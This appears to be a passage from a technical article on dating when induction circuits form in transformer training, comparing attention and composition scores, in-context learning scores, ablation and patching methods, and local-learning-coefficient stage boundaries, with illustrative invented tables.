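# Dating the formation of induction circuits: learning-coefficient stage boundaries compared with ablation and clamping

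## What an induction circuit is and what it means to date one

An induction circuit is a mechanism inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, that continues patterns from earlier in the text. If token B followed token A earlier and A appears again, the circuit raises the probability of B. Researchers write this as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. The circuit combines two attention heads in different layers, a previous-token head and an induction head. A model starts with random weights and no induction circuit. If it has two or more layers, it normally learns one during training, usually over a short stretch.

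Dating an induction circuit means finding the stretch of training during which it forms. One way is to score the heads or disable them at successive points in training. The other is to track the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how much room there is to change a model's weights without changing its loss. This second method doesn't involve examining the heads.

### Attention heads, the residual stream and the loss

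A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the weights to lower the next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, averaged over many positions and texts. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A probability of 0.5 for the actual next token gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6 nats.

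Every position carries a long vector, the residual stream, from input to output. It starts as a representation of the token at that position. Each layer reads from it and adds its output to it, so later layers work on the running sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, which layers use to pass information to one another and which does no processing itself.

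Attention heads move information from one position to another. A head computes three smaller vectors from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. It then takes the weighted sum of the values, transforms it and adds it to the stream at the current position. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions a head attends to, while the values determine what information it moves. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none can use another's output. Most transformers also contain multilayer perceptrons, which transform each position separately, but much of the research on induction uses "attention-only" models without them.

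### The circuit at work on a surname

A model reading the text "Varnholt signed the lease in March. In June the landlord sued Varnholt" might split the surname into two tokens, "Varn" and "holt". The name is made up, so nothing in the training data links the two halves. When the model reaches the second "Varn", it has to predict what follows.

At the first occurrence, the previous-token head attends from "holt" to the preceding token, "Varn", and adds a vector to the residual stream at "holt" that encodes "the token before this one was Varn". The stream at "holt" now holds the token's own identity and, in other directions, the identity of the token before it. The head does the same at every position in the text.

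At the second "Varn", the induction head in a later layer forms its query from the current token, but its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote. The query for "Varn" therefore matches the key at "holt", the token after the first "Varn". The induction head attends there, reads the identity of "holt" through the value, and raises the probability of "holt" as the next token. Elhage and colleagues call this one-token shift of the keys the central trick. When the current token has not occurred before, the induction heads in their model attend to the first token and do nothing.

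Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, break the same process into five steps:

1. The earlier head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token into the current position's stream.
3. The later head reads its query, key and value from the right parts of the stream.
4. It matches the query to the key.
5. It copies the value to the output.

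Predicting "holt" requires all five, and they may not form at the same time. This is one reason there is no obvious single answer to when the circuit formed.

The rule works for any A and B. Elhage and colleagues showed it working on sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics are useless. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then defined an induction head as one that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and makes that token more likely as the output.

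A single layer cannot do this, because there the key at "holt" depends on "holt" alone and carries no trace of "Varn". What a one-layer model can learn is a table of rules such as "if *holt* appeared earlier and the current token is *Varn*, raise *holt*". It has to pick up each such rule from training data, which is no help with a new surname. Olsson and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the architecture. They blended each key with the key one position back,

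$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. This supplies the one-token shift for free. One-layer models then gained an ability to use context that they otherwise never develop, and models with two layers gained it earlier in training than before. The shift has another possible source, though. In GPT-2 the same researchers saw evidence of induction heads that work through position information, and that route has no previous-token head to date.

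### The 2022 observation

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how much each model gained from context using what is now called the in-context learning (ICL) score, the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. A more negative score means a larger gain. In models with more than one layer, the gain rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 within a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed at that level. Induction heads appeared in the same window, as did a bump in the training loss, the only place where the curve stopped flattening smoothly. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little gain from context.

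A bump in the average loss is striking because the average covers so many tokens that most new abilities don't visibly change it. Individual predictions also changed in ways that fit the mechanism. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at predicting the later tokens of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

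The window dates the change only coarsely, because just one of the larger models' snapshots lies inside it. Those models had only 14 or 15 saved snapshots, each at twice the step count of the one before. One fell at 2.15 billion tokens and the next, where the number of tokens per step stayed constant, at about 4.3 billion. The small models, with one to six layers, had 200 snapshots about 50 million tokens apart, and in them the change came at 1 to 3 billion tokens.

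The date also varies between training runs. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, note that published figures range from 64 million to 3 billion tokens. In their experiments, batch size (the number of sequences per weight update) and context length predicted the date well, while model size made no significant difference. According to their fitted formula, doubling the batch size makes the heads form after about 55% more tokens but about 23% fewer updates. Two dates are therefore comparable only if they come from the same run and use the same unit.

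### Checkpoints, ablation and activation patching

Researchers usually save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at chosen points in training and measure each one afterwards. They therefore can't date a circuit's formation more precisely than the interval between neighbouring checkpoints.

High attention from the second "Varn" to "holt" shows where a head attends. It does not show that the prediction depends on that head. Ablation tests this by replacing the head's output and measuring what the model loses. If $M$ is some measure of performance, such as the log-probability of "holt", the effect of the head is

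$$M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{run with the head's output replaced}).$$

The replacement can be zero, the head's average output over many texts, or its output on another text. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that zero is an arbitrary value that can push a model well outside its usual range of activations, whereas an average removes only the information that varies from text to text.

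Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define activation patching as overwriting some activations with ones stored from a run on a different input. They treat ablation with a value from another text as the same technique, so the border between the two terms is loose. Suppose the first surname in the example becomes "Bramholt". The previous-token head now writes "Bram" at the position of "holt", so the second "Varn" has no match. A researcher can then insert what that head wrote at "holt" in the original run into the altered run. If the probability of "holt" recovers, the information about the preceding token travels through that head.

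Both techniques examine one finished checkpoint at a time, though a researcher can repeat them across a series of checkpoints. Clamping instead holds part of the computation at a chosen value throughout training, so it changes how the model learns.

### One curve, three dates

Whatever the measurement, the result is a curve over checkpoints, and for induction heads it tends to be S-shaped. Here is an invented one, the attention that an induction head pays to the correct earlier token:

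| Training step | 8,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 12,000 | 13,000 | 14,000 | 15,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The score rises by 0.80. It has covered 10% of that rise at step 10,000 (the onset, with a score of 0.18), 50% at step 12,000 (the midpoint, 0.50) and 90% at step 14,000 (the completion, 0.82). All three are correct dates for the same event. But if one team reports onsets and another reports midpoints, the first team's signal will seem to lead by 2,000 steps even when both have measured the same curve. With checkpoints only at steps 8,000 and 16,000, all three dates can only be placed somewhere between those two steps.

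Published work uses different rules to date a circuit. Aoyama and colleagues fit a series of straight lines to the attention score and take the first bend, which is an onset. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, takes the first checkpoint at which a head's score passes a fixed cut-off. That date depends on the cut-off chosen. On the invented curve, a cut-off of 0.3 gives step 11,000 and one of 0.6 gives step 13,000. Xu dates the induction heads in OLMoE, a language model with public checkpoints, to 20 billion tokens, but this is only an upper limit because no earlier checkpoint is available. Deciding which heads to date is also complicated, because in the three models that Xu followed, the heads that passed the cut-off when the circuit formed overlapped by only about a third with those that passed it at the end of training.

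The date assigned to an induction circuit depends as much on which curve is used as on which point is chosen on it. Aoyama and colleagues found that the share of repeated tokens a model predicts correctly rises slightly later than the attention scores of its heads. This is partly because only the model's top-ranked token counts as its prediction, so a correct token that climbs from last place to second is still a miss. More generally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that changes inside a model and changes in its behaviour need not happen together or be equally abrupt.

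An onset marks when a change becomes visible on a particular curve, and relevant learning may have been under way for some time before that. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training, although the induction scores jumped. In Singh and colleagues' experiments on a small image-labelling task, the loss stayed flat while the model guessed between the two labels in its context, then fell suddenly to almost zero. They attribute this shape to several parts of the circuit having to develop together.

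### Do the two kinds of date agree?

Ablation and patching require a researcher to know which heads to test, on which texts, and with which measure of success. Estimating the LLC does not, and Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, present it as a way to detect changes "without requiring a mechanistic understanding in advance". They estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters and divided the run into stages at the points where the LLC curve is flat. If such boundaries reliably coincide with the circuit's formation, they could help researchers find changes in models whose mechanisms nobody has worked out. Barez and colleagues note that the evidence so far is largely retrospective, with researchers matching boundaries to known events after training.

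A flat point on the LLC curve comes before or after a stretch of change, so it is most naturally compared with the onset or completion of change on a head's curve. Comparing it with the midpoint would show a gap even if the two changes coincided. The induction circuit suits this comparison because its parts are known and each can be tested separately. The LLC boundary may fall before the change in the heads, after it, or at a checkpoint too close to tell the two apart.

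## Scoring the circuit at each checkpoint: attention, composition and in-context learning

The easiest way to date an induction circuit is to score every checkpoint and plot the results. Attention scores and the ICL score come from forward passes, in which the model reads test text and makes predictions, while composition scores come from the weights alone. None of these scores requires disabling or replacing anything inside the model. Because they measure different parts of the circuit, they can give different dates for the same training run.

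### Attention on random tokens

The previous-token matching score is a head's attention from the last token of a sequence to the token just before it. Hoogland and colleagues average it over 10,000 sequences of 16 to 64 tokens and use the same sequences at every checkpoint. Each sequence is a special start token followed by random tokens, so a high score has to come from position rather than from associations between words. The score shows that the head attends to the previous token, but not that it copies that token forward in a form the induction head can use. Previous-token heads may also help a model learn common short sequences, in which case their score can rise for reasons unrelated to induction.

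The prefix-matching score is the equivalent for the induction head. Aoyama and colleagues take a random sequence of $n$ tokens, usually 50, and repeat it once. They then average the attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence:

$$\text{prefix matching} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}\alpha(i,\;i-n+1),$$

where $\alpha(i,j)$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. In the sequence K R T M K R T M, $n$ is 4 and the second R stands at position 6. Its target is position 3, the T that followed the first R. A head that spread its attention evenly over the six available positions would give T about 0.17, and a perfect induction head would give it 1.

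Hoogland and colleagues use longer sequences of 128 tokens with a single repeat. Each half contains one A, and a B immediately follows the first A, with random other tokens elsewhere. Their written definition has the head attend to the first A, but an induction head attends to the B. A head that attends to the earlier copy of the current token is a different kind, called a duplicate-token head. The definition is probably a mistake, since they credit the score to Olsson and colleagues, but it matters for reproducing the curve.

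Some researchers compare attention to the right token with attention elsewhere. On the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", Singh and colleagues subtract the attention to 1 from the attention to 0, which gives a score between −1 and 1. Xu divides the attention on the right token by the average attention on the others, and counts a head as an induction head when this ratio, its selectivity, reaches 50. On Xu's 256-token sequences, a head reaches that threshold with only about a sixth of its attention on the right token. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.3 for the prefix-matching score, so a head that is still forming could meet Xu's threshold but not this one.

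### Attention to a token and use of it

A head can attend to the right token without making the model predict it. Olsson and colleagues therefore score copying separately, by how much a head raises the probability of the tokens it attends to. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found a head that copies text literally, with a prefix-matching score of 0.75 and a copying score of 0.89. Another head, which helps to translate between English, French and German, scored 0.85 for prefix matching but 0.20 for copying. They suspect that later layers have to process its output further. On prefix matching alone, the translation head looks like the better induction head. Models also contain heads that suppress copying, as *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) points out, and attention does not show whether a head raises or lowers the probability of the tokens it attends to.

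*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that a high prefix-matching score, which is based on attention, is enough to identify induction heads, while a copying score is a poor guide. It cites an earlier experiment that removed heads in order of copying score, starting with the lowest. Copying ability fell almost steadily from the first removals, which suggests that nearly all heads copy a little. This is a good reason not to select heads by their copying scores, but it doesn't show that the model starts to rely on a head when the head's attention score rises.

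In fully trained models, a head's prefix-matching score is only loosely related to how much the model relies on that head. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small models, yet disabling the top-scoring head had a weak or non-significant effect in the GPT-2 family. Models with higher top scores tended to gain more from context (a rank correlation of 0.57), but with only eight models this could be chance.

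A model with a low prefix-matching score may still be able to copy. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) trained models with a penalty on prefix-matching attention. Two settings of the penalty lowered the score, but the models still learned to repeat random sequences by reading the information from positions one step away from the usual target. The number of induction heads is also a poor measure of copying ability. *Copy-Paste Language Models* describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a built-in copying component. On 128-token sequences, they had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, but copied better.

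*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from "concept-level" induction heads, which copy whole words and attend to the ends of words that span several tokens. The usual test uses random tokens, which contain no words, so it dates only token-level induction. The test suits a comparison with the simple circuit of a two-layer model, but it misses part of what larger models do with repeated text.

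One partial remedy is logit attribution, which measures what a head contributes to the model's output. A logit is the number a model assigns to each possible next token before it converts these numbers into probabilities. Aoyama and colleagues multiply a head's output $x$ by the head's output matrix and the model's final matrix,

$$x\,W_O\,U,$$

and calculate how much of the positive contribution goes to the correct token. This covers only the direct path from head to output, so it would understate a head like the translation head, whose output later layers seem to transform. In their own small models, logit attribution and prefix matching rose at about the same time. So did the correct token's average rank among the model's predictions. For ordinary training runs of this size, then, an attention score gives a reasonable date for the behaviour too, although other models could differ.

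### Composition in the weights

Composition scores measure whether one head writes to the part of the residual stream that another head reads. For an induction circuit, the relevant kind is K-composition, in which the later head's keys read what the earlier head wrote. Call the two heads 1 and 2. The matrix $W_{OV}^{1}$ describes what head 1 writes for a given input, and $W_{QK}^{2}$ describes how head 2 compares queries with keys. The score that Hoogland and colleagues take from Elhage and colleagues is

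$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{2}\,W_{OV}^{1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{2}\rVert_F\;\lVert W_{OV}^{1}\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Suppose each head uses just one direction in the stream. If head 1 writes along the direction that head 2's keys read, the score is 1. If the two directions are at right angles, it is 0. Unrelated heads rarely score exactly 0, because random directions overlap slightly. In a stream with $d$ dimensions their typical score is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.06 for the 256 dimensions of Hoogland and colleagues' model. A score of 0.06 there is no evidence of a circuit.

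K-composition can be measured without test text, and it can reveal connections between heads that don't yet affect attention. In the two-layer model, the heads that later became the previous-token and induction heads began to compose before their attention patterns or the model's outputs had measurably changed. A date based on K-composition may therefore be earlier than one based on prefix matching for the same circuit.

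The composition score is also harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues computed a variant that uses the later head's key matrix in place of $W_{QK}$, so their values are not directly comparable with those of Hoogland and colleagues. Their variant recovered the strongest connections in their model, but the other values were noisy. Disabling heads gave a much clearer map, in which several previous-token heads fed several induction heads. The score is hard to interpret partly because its formula counts every direction the weights could use, including those that real text seldom activates. It also has no sign, so a head that looks for matching tokens and one that avoids them can have the same score.

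Olsson and colleagues used a different weight-based measure that deals with the sign. They combine the later head's weights with those of each earlier head, counting earlier heads that attend to the previous token more heavily, and add up the eigenvalues of the result. A large positive sum means that the later head matches tokens with copies of themselves. In small models this measure agreed well with prefix matching. Its curve over training also bends conspicuously at about 5 billion tokens, after the induction heads had formed, because of a scheduled change in weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights during training. A bend in the curve can therefore be unrelated to induction.

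### The in-context learning score

The ICL score, the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, describes the whole model, so it requires no knowledge of which heads matter. Hoogland and colleagues average it over 100,000 texts. The following losses are invented:

| Model | Loss at 50th token | Loss at 500th token | ICL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 4.10 | 4.00 | −0.10 |
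| Later checkpoint | 3.60 | 3.20 | −0.40 |
| Later checkpoint with an unrelated head disabled | 3.90 | 3.40 | −0.50 |

A score of −0.40 means the model typically gives the actual token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, since $e^{0.4}\approx1.5$. Between the first two rows, the model learns to gain more from context. In the third row, its predictions are worse at both positions, but its score improves because they worsen more at position 50.

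Olsson and colleagues saw this in real models, where disabling most non-induction heads appeared to increase in-context learning. They suggest that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or context, so damaging its ability to use general knowledge makes context matter for more tokens. The score will also move during training if anything changes early and late losses by different amounts.

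The score also covers every use of context, from recognising a document's language to following its topic. This matters less in small attention-only models, where induction heads account for almost all of the gain. Larger models have more ways to use context, and Aoyama and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt, who attribute learning from worked examples to a separate group of heads.

The ICL score is of little use for dating anything after its initial jump, because it then stays roughly level. A circuit could gain or lose heads later without visibly changing the score. Olsson and colleagues found almost the same level in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict better throughout the context, but most of their advantage comes within the first ten tokens, so it cancels out of the difference in loss that defines the score.

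Researchers have used several of these scores on the same circuit. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a later study of the two-layer model, lists its previous-token heads as 0:1 and 0:4 and its induction heads as 1:6 and 1:7 (layer:head, both counted from 0). It notes that one earlier analysis tracked the circuit with prefix matching and the ICL score, while another, by Wang and colleagues, used K-composition.

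### Dates in models with a billion parameters

Xu applied the selectivity test to three larger models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token. Xu planned to test ten checkpoints per model, spaced further apart as training went on, but OLMoE ended up with eight. Xu dates the induction circuit's formation to the first checkpoint at which at least three heads reach a selectivity of 50.

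| Model | Last checkpoint below three heads | First checkpoint with three heads | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 1.1 billion tokens | 6.3 billion | 5.2 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 10 billion | 23 billion | 13 billion |
| OLMoE | none available | 20 billion | unknown |

The gap for OLMo 1B is five times as wide as the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads appear. Its date also depends heavily on the three-head rule, because its finished circuit has only three heads. One of them had passed the test by 2 billion tokens, the earliest public checkpoint, and two had passed by 10 billion. The date of 23 billion is when a third head passed, at least 21 billion tokens after the first. All three heads of the finished circuit pass together only at the last checkpoint, after about 3 trillion tokens.

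For Pythia 1B, Xu's data allow a narrower estimate. To find out how high selectivity can get by chance, Xu measured attention to randomly chosen positions at five checkpoints, four of which are not in the main series. At the earliest of the five, after about 2.1 billion tokens, the strongest head had a selectivity of 125 on the real test. At least one head therefore crossed the threshold between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, well before the published date of about 6 billion. It is unclear when the other two did.

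The selectivity test also misses heads that the circuit needs. One OLMoE head attends to earlier copies of the current token and never scores above 1 for induction, yet disabling it reduces the model's accuracy on induction. Two of the strongest early induction heads in OLMoE later changed to this duplicate-token pattern, so they were no longer counted even though they still contributed.

Xu also measures the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a head's output varies across test sequences. It rises earlier than selectivity. In the head that became Pythia 1B's strongest induction head, it jumped from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, when the head's selectivity was only 0.2. Xu describes this as a twelvefold lead in tokens, but that figure uses the 6.3-billion-token checkpoint as the end point. If this was the head that scored 125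 at 2.1 billion tokens, the lead is fourfold at most. The ratio rises similarly in heads that specialise in other tasks, so it can't date induction by itself. Singh and colleagues caution more generally that scores tracked across checkpoints are correlational, and that an early rise in one does not show that it causes what follows.

### Predicting the date

Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts the onset from the training settings alone. With a batch of $B$ sequences, each $C$ tokens long, the number of training tokens at onset is

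$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}.$$

Pythia 1B trained on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for which the formula gives a date of about 0.8 billion tokens, or 390 updates. This fits Xu's measurements, in which the future top head had a selectivity of 3.9 at 1.1 billion tokens, already above the chance level of about 2 but far below 50. The agreement is not an independent test, because Aoyama and colleagues used Pythia models, among others, to establish the formula. Predicted and observed dates correlate at 0.986, but individual predictions could still be noticeably wrong because the settings range so widely, from 500 to 2 million tokens per update.

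The difference between onset and threshold also resolves an apparent conflict over OLMo. Aoyama and colleagues excluded the OLMo models because they thought that even the earliest checkpoint, which they put at 4 billion tokens, probably came after the transition. Xu's date is 23 billion tokens, but Xu also found that one head had passed by 2 billion, which supports Aoyama and colleagues' view.

When Aoyama and colleagues increased the share of text passages with repeated token pairs, prefix matching rose more steeply and reached a higher level, but its onset did not shift significantly. A fixed cut-off would have given those runs earlier dates. Larger batches produced weaker induction heads at the end of training, which might reach a high cut-off late or never. A cut-off set as a percentage of each run's own rise is therefore safer for comparing runs.

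Induction heads don't form if repetition is too rare or too unreliable. In one set of experiments, a tenth of the tokens repeated an earlier token. Heads formed when the token that had followed the earlier occurrence also followed the repeat at least 30% of the time, but not when this happened 20% of the time.

According to the formula, doubling the context length cuts the number of updates before onset by about 35% but raises the number of tokens by about 30%. In a theoretical study of a modified transformer on a simpler task, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found instead that the time to emergence grows with the square of the context length. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another synthetic study. A longer context makes the right token harder to find, which slows learning, but in natural text it also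 supplies more tokens per update and more repeated pairs. The second effect seems to be stronger in Aoyama and colleagues' language models.

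## Ablating and patching heads across checkpoints

A researcher can find out when a model starts to depend on a head by disabling that head at every checkpoint and plotting how much worse the model performs.

### From damage to a date

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the heads to test, singly or as a group.
2. Choose what replaces their output: zero, their average output, or their output on another text.
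3. Choose the test texts and a measure of performance, such as loss or accuracy.
4. Run every checkpoint with and without the replacement, and record the difference.
5. Plot the differences and read off the onset or midpoint.

If we measure the effect of ablation by loss, a head's ablation score is the loss with its output replaced minus the normal loss, so a positive score means the model predicts worse without the head. Average or resampled outputs used as replacements have to come from the same checkpoint, because a head's typical output changes during training.

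Ablating every head at every checkpoint takes a lot of computing. Olsson and colleagues set heads to zero one at a time in their small models and measured the loss on 10,000 texts each time. Their six-layer models have 72 heads and 200 snapshots each, so testing every head at every snapshot of one model takes 14,400 evaluations. They ran no ablations on their larger models.

From the start of the abrupt change until the end of training, the gain from context in the small attention-only models depended on the induction heads. The ablation date therefore roughly matches the date from prefix matching. The snapshots were only 50 million tokens apart, so a large gap between the two dates would have been visible.

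The same researchers also compared the effect of each ablation with the abrupt change. They recorded the loss on 10,000 individual tokens before and after the change, then checked whether removing a head shifted those losses in the same direction as the change had or in the opposite one. Removing an induction head shifted them in the opposite direction, as if undoing the change. This is good evidence of what the heads do, but it doesn't provide an independent date, because the researcher has to choose the start and end of the change before calculating anything.

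### The replacement value

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) tried all three replacements throughout the training of the two-layer model. For resampling, they replaced each text's activations with those from another text in the same batch of 25.

The choice made little difference to the shape of most curves. The scores of the previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4 and of the induction head 1:7 all rose during LM4, the fourth of the run's five stages as divided by the LLC curve, which begins at about step 8,500. The other induction head, 1:6, was harder to tell apart from its neighbours.

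Head 1:3, which helps to complete phrases such as "neither … nor", was an exception. Its score peaked at the boundary between the second and third stages, but only when ablation meant setting its output to zero. A researcher who had used only this method might have dated an event there, but the peak is more likely an artefact of the method. Running a second kind of ablation is an easy way to check for such artefacts.

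### Preserving patterns or values

A first-layer head can affect a two-layer model's output by changing where second-layer heads attend, changing the information they move, or contributing to the output directly. Ordinary ablation removes all three effects at once.

Pattern-preserving ablation leaves the first route intact:

1. Run the model normally and store the attention patterns of the second-layer heads.
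2. Run it again on the same input with the output of the chosen first-layer heads set to zero.
3. During this second run, put the stored patterns back. The second-layer heads then attend to the same positions as before, but their values come from the altered residual stream.

In value-preserving ablation, the researcher instead stores the second-layer values and puts them back, while the model recalculates the attention patterns from the altered stream.

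Singh and colleagues used both on a model trained on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The model sees two characters, each followed by a label, and then must label a third image that matches one of them. It has two layers of eight heads, and first-layer heads 1, 2 and 5 attend to the previous token. Its accuracy is 99.99% with nothing removed.

| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with patterns preserved | Accuracy with values preserved |
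|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 5 (previous-token heads) | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |
| All eight | 55% | 11% |

Removing the previous-token heads does almost no harm if the second layer keeps its attention patterns, but accuracy falls by 30 percentage points if the model has to recalculate them. These heads therefore matter because they determine where the induction heads attend. The other five heads matter for the information they supply, which the induction heads copy.

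Oddly, with patterns preserved, removing five heads does more damage than removing all eight. This is probably because the previous-token heads also add unhelpful information to the values, since removing one of these heads improved accuracy in some of Singh and colleagues' other tests.

The type of ablation can therefore determine whether we can date a previous-token head's formation. With patterns preserved, the head's curve could stay almost flat while the circuit forms. Olsson and colleagues use pattern-preserving ablation for their main results. This makes no difference for the induction heads in their attention-only models, which are in the last layer and have no later patterns to influence. But it hides most of what the previous-token heads contribute, so those results date only the second half of the circuit.

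Ablating the first layer while preserving both patterns and values cuts only its direct route to the output. When Singh and colleagues did this in the finished model, accuracy fell by just 0.01 percentage points. They repeated the test at every checkpoint and found that, before the sudden fall in loss, the first-layer heads did contribute directly to the output, perhaps through simple rules about pairs of tokens. That contribution faded as the induction heads formed, while the second layer's grew. An ordinary ablation of the first layer would therefore have hurt performance before any induction circuit existed.

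### Redundant heads

All eight second-layer heads in the Omniglot model behave like induction heads to some degree. Removing Head 3, the strongest, from the finished model lowers accuracy by about 1%. Removing any other single head has almost no effect.

Singh and colleagues then switched off every second-layer head except one. Head 3 alone reached 98% accuracy and Head 2 alone reached 75%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two labels in the context. Removing Head 3 lowers accuracy so little because the seven weaker heads together can almost replace it.

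These tests used the finished model, but the same redundancy would distort a curve over training. In the following invented example, a model has two induction heads, A and B, and A forms first. All figures are accuracies in per cent or differences in percentage points.

| Training step | Both heads | Only A | Only B | Cost of removing A | Cost of removing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
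| 12,000 | 80 | 79 | 52 | 28 | 1 |
| 14,000 | 97 | 95 | 75 | 22 | 2 |
| 16,000 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 3 | 1 |

Performance with B alone climbs from 50% to 97%, with a midpoint near step 14,000. Removing B never lowers performance by more than two points, so a five-point cut-off would give B no formation date. The drop from removing A grows and then shrinks, because B gradually becomes able to perform the same function. If the first available checkpoint were at step 16,000, A would look unimportant too.

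Keeping only one head solves this problem, but it measures what that head can do when the others are off, which may be more than it contributes when they are on. It also works best on a narrow task, because switching off most of the heads in a language model would damage many predictions that have nothing to do with induction.

Previous-token heads can also be redundant. Only Head 2 seemed important when Singh and colleagues removed these heads one at a time, but Heads 1 and 5 could also support induction when all the others were removed. First-layer Head 2 and second-layer Head 3 alone reached 90% with the second-layer values preserved.

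It also helps to measure loss instead of accuracy, because accuracy can't rise much further once it is near 100%. When Singh and colleagues switched the induction heads back on from strongest to weakest, each one lowered the loss further. Another useful choice is to remove a whole group of heads at once, so that they can't replace each other. Xu does this and compares the result with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. The comparison matters because removing any group of heads does some damage.

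### Heads whose role changes

Redundancy makes a date too late or removes it altogether. A date can also be too early if a head is useful for something else before it joins the circuit.

Wang and colleagues found signs that two heads in the two-layer model changed roles during training. They replaced each head's output with its average, searched 100,000 training samples for the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most, and sorted these tokens by the kind of pattern involved. They did this at step 8,500 and at the end of training, step 50,000. At step 8,500, heads 0:1 and 0:4 appeared to be helping with n-grams, which are common short sequences of tokens. They settled into their role as previous-token heads in the induction circuit only later.

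Several other heads changed too. Head 0:7 first helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions", and later became involved in matching brackets. Head 0:0 helped predict "ago" in phrases like "years ago", a role that head 1:0 had taken over by the end of training.

If ablating head 0:1 at step 8,500 raises the model's loss on ordinary text, much of the increase may come from worse n-gram prediction. Using that increase to date the start of the induction circuit would put the date too early. The head's previous-token score could also rise because the head helps predict n-grams, so it is safer to test the ablation on repeated random sequences.

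Path patching is a more specific test, which follows the effect of one head through another. Wang and colleagues used it on head 1:5, which matches brackets, to find when it began to depend on a group of first-layer heads. They ran the model with the first-layer group ablated and stored the output of 1:5. Then they ran the model normally but inserted the stored output, so any extra loss had to come from the first-layer group's effect on 1:5. For nested brackets, the loss began to rise at about the time they had predicted from changes in the heads' learning coefficients. The same method, with 0:1 and 0:4 as the sources and 1:6 and 1:7 as the receivers, would date the connection between the two halves of the induction circuit. The heads' role in predicting n-grams would affect that date much less.

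Replacing a head's real attention with an idealised version can also test how much of the head's usefulness comes from the expected mechanism. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes doing this in two-layer models, in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the preceding token recovered 99% of the loss that ablating the head would cause. For the induction head, a simple version of the [A][B] … [A] rule recovered about 65%, and allowing for longer matches added another 10%. Roughly a quarter of the induction head's effect therefore came from something else. A similar share of the effect in an induction head's ablation curve may have little to do with simple induction.

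A head's role can keep changing long after the circuit forms. In Pythia 1B, Xu found that one head with no sign of induction at formation ended training with a selectivity of 113, above the threshold of 50. Another had a selectivity of 164 at formation, among the highest in the model, but fell to about the threshold. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. A researcher who chose heads from the finished model and traced them backwards would therefore miss some of the heads that performed induction early in training.

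Former induction heads that turn into duplicate-token heads still contribute, despite their low selectivity. Xu's group ablations showed that the model no longer relies on former induction heads that become attention sinks, which attend to the first token regardless of the text.

### Tracking circuits in public models

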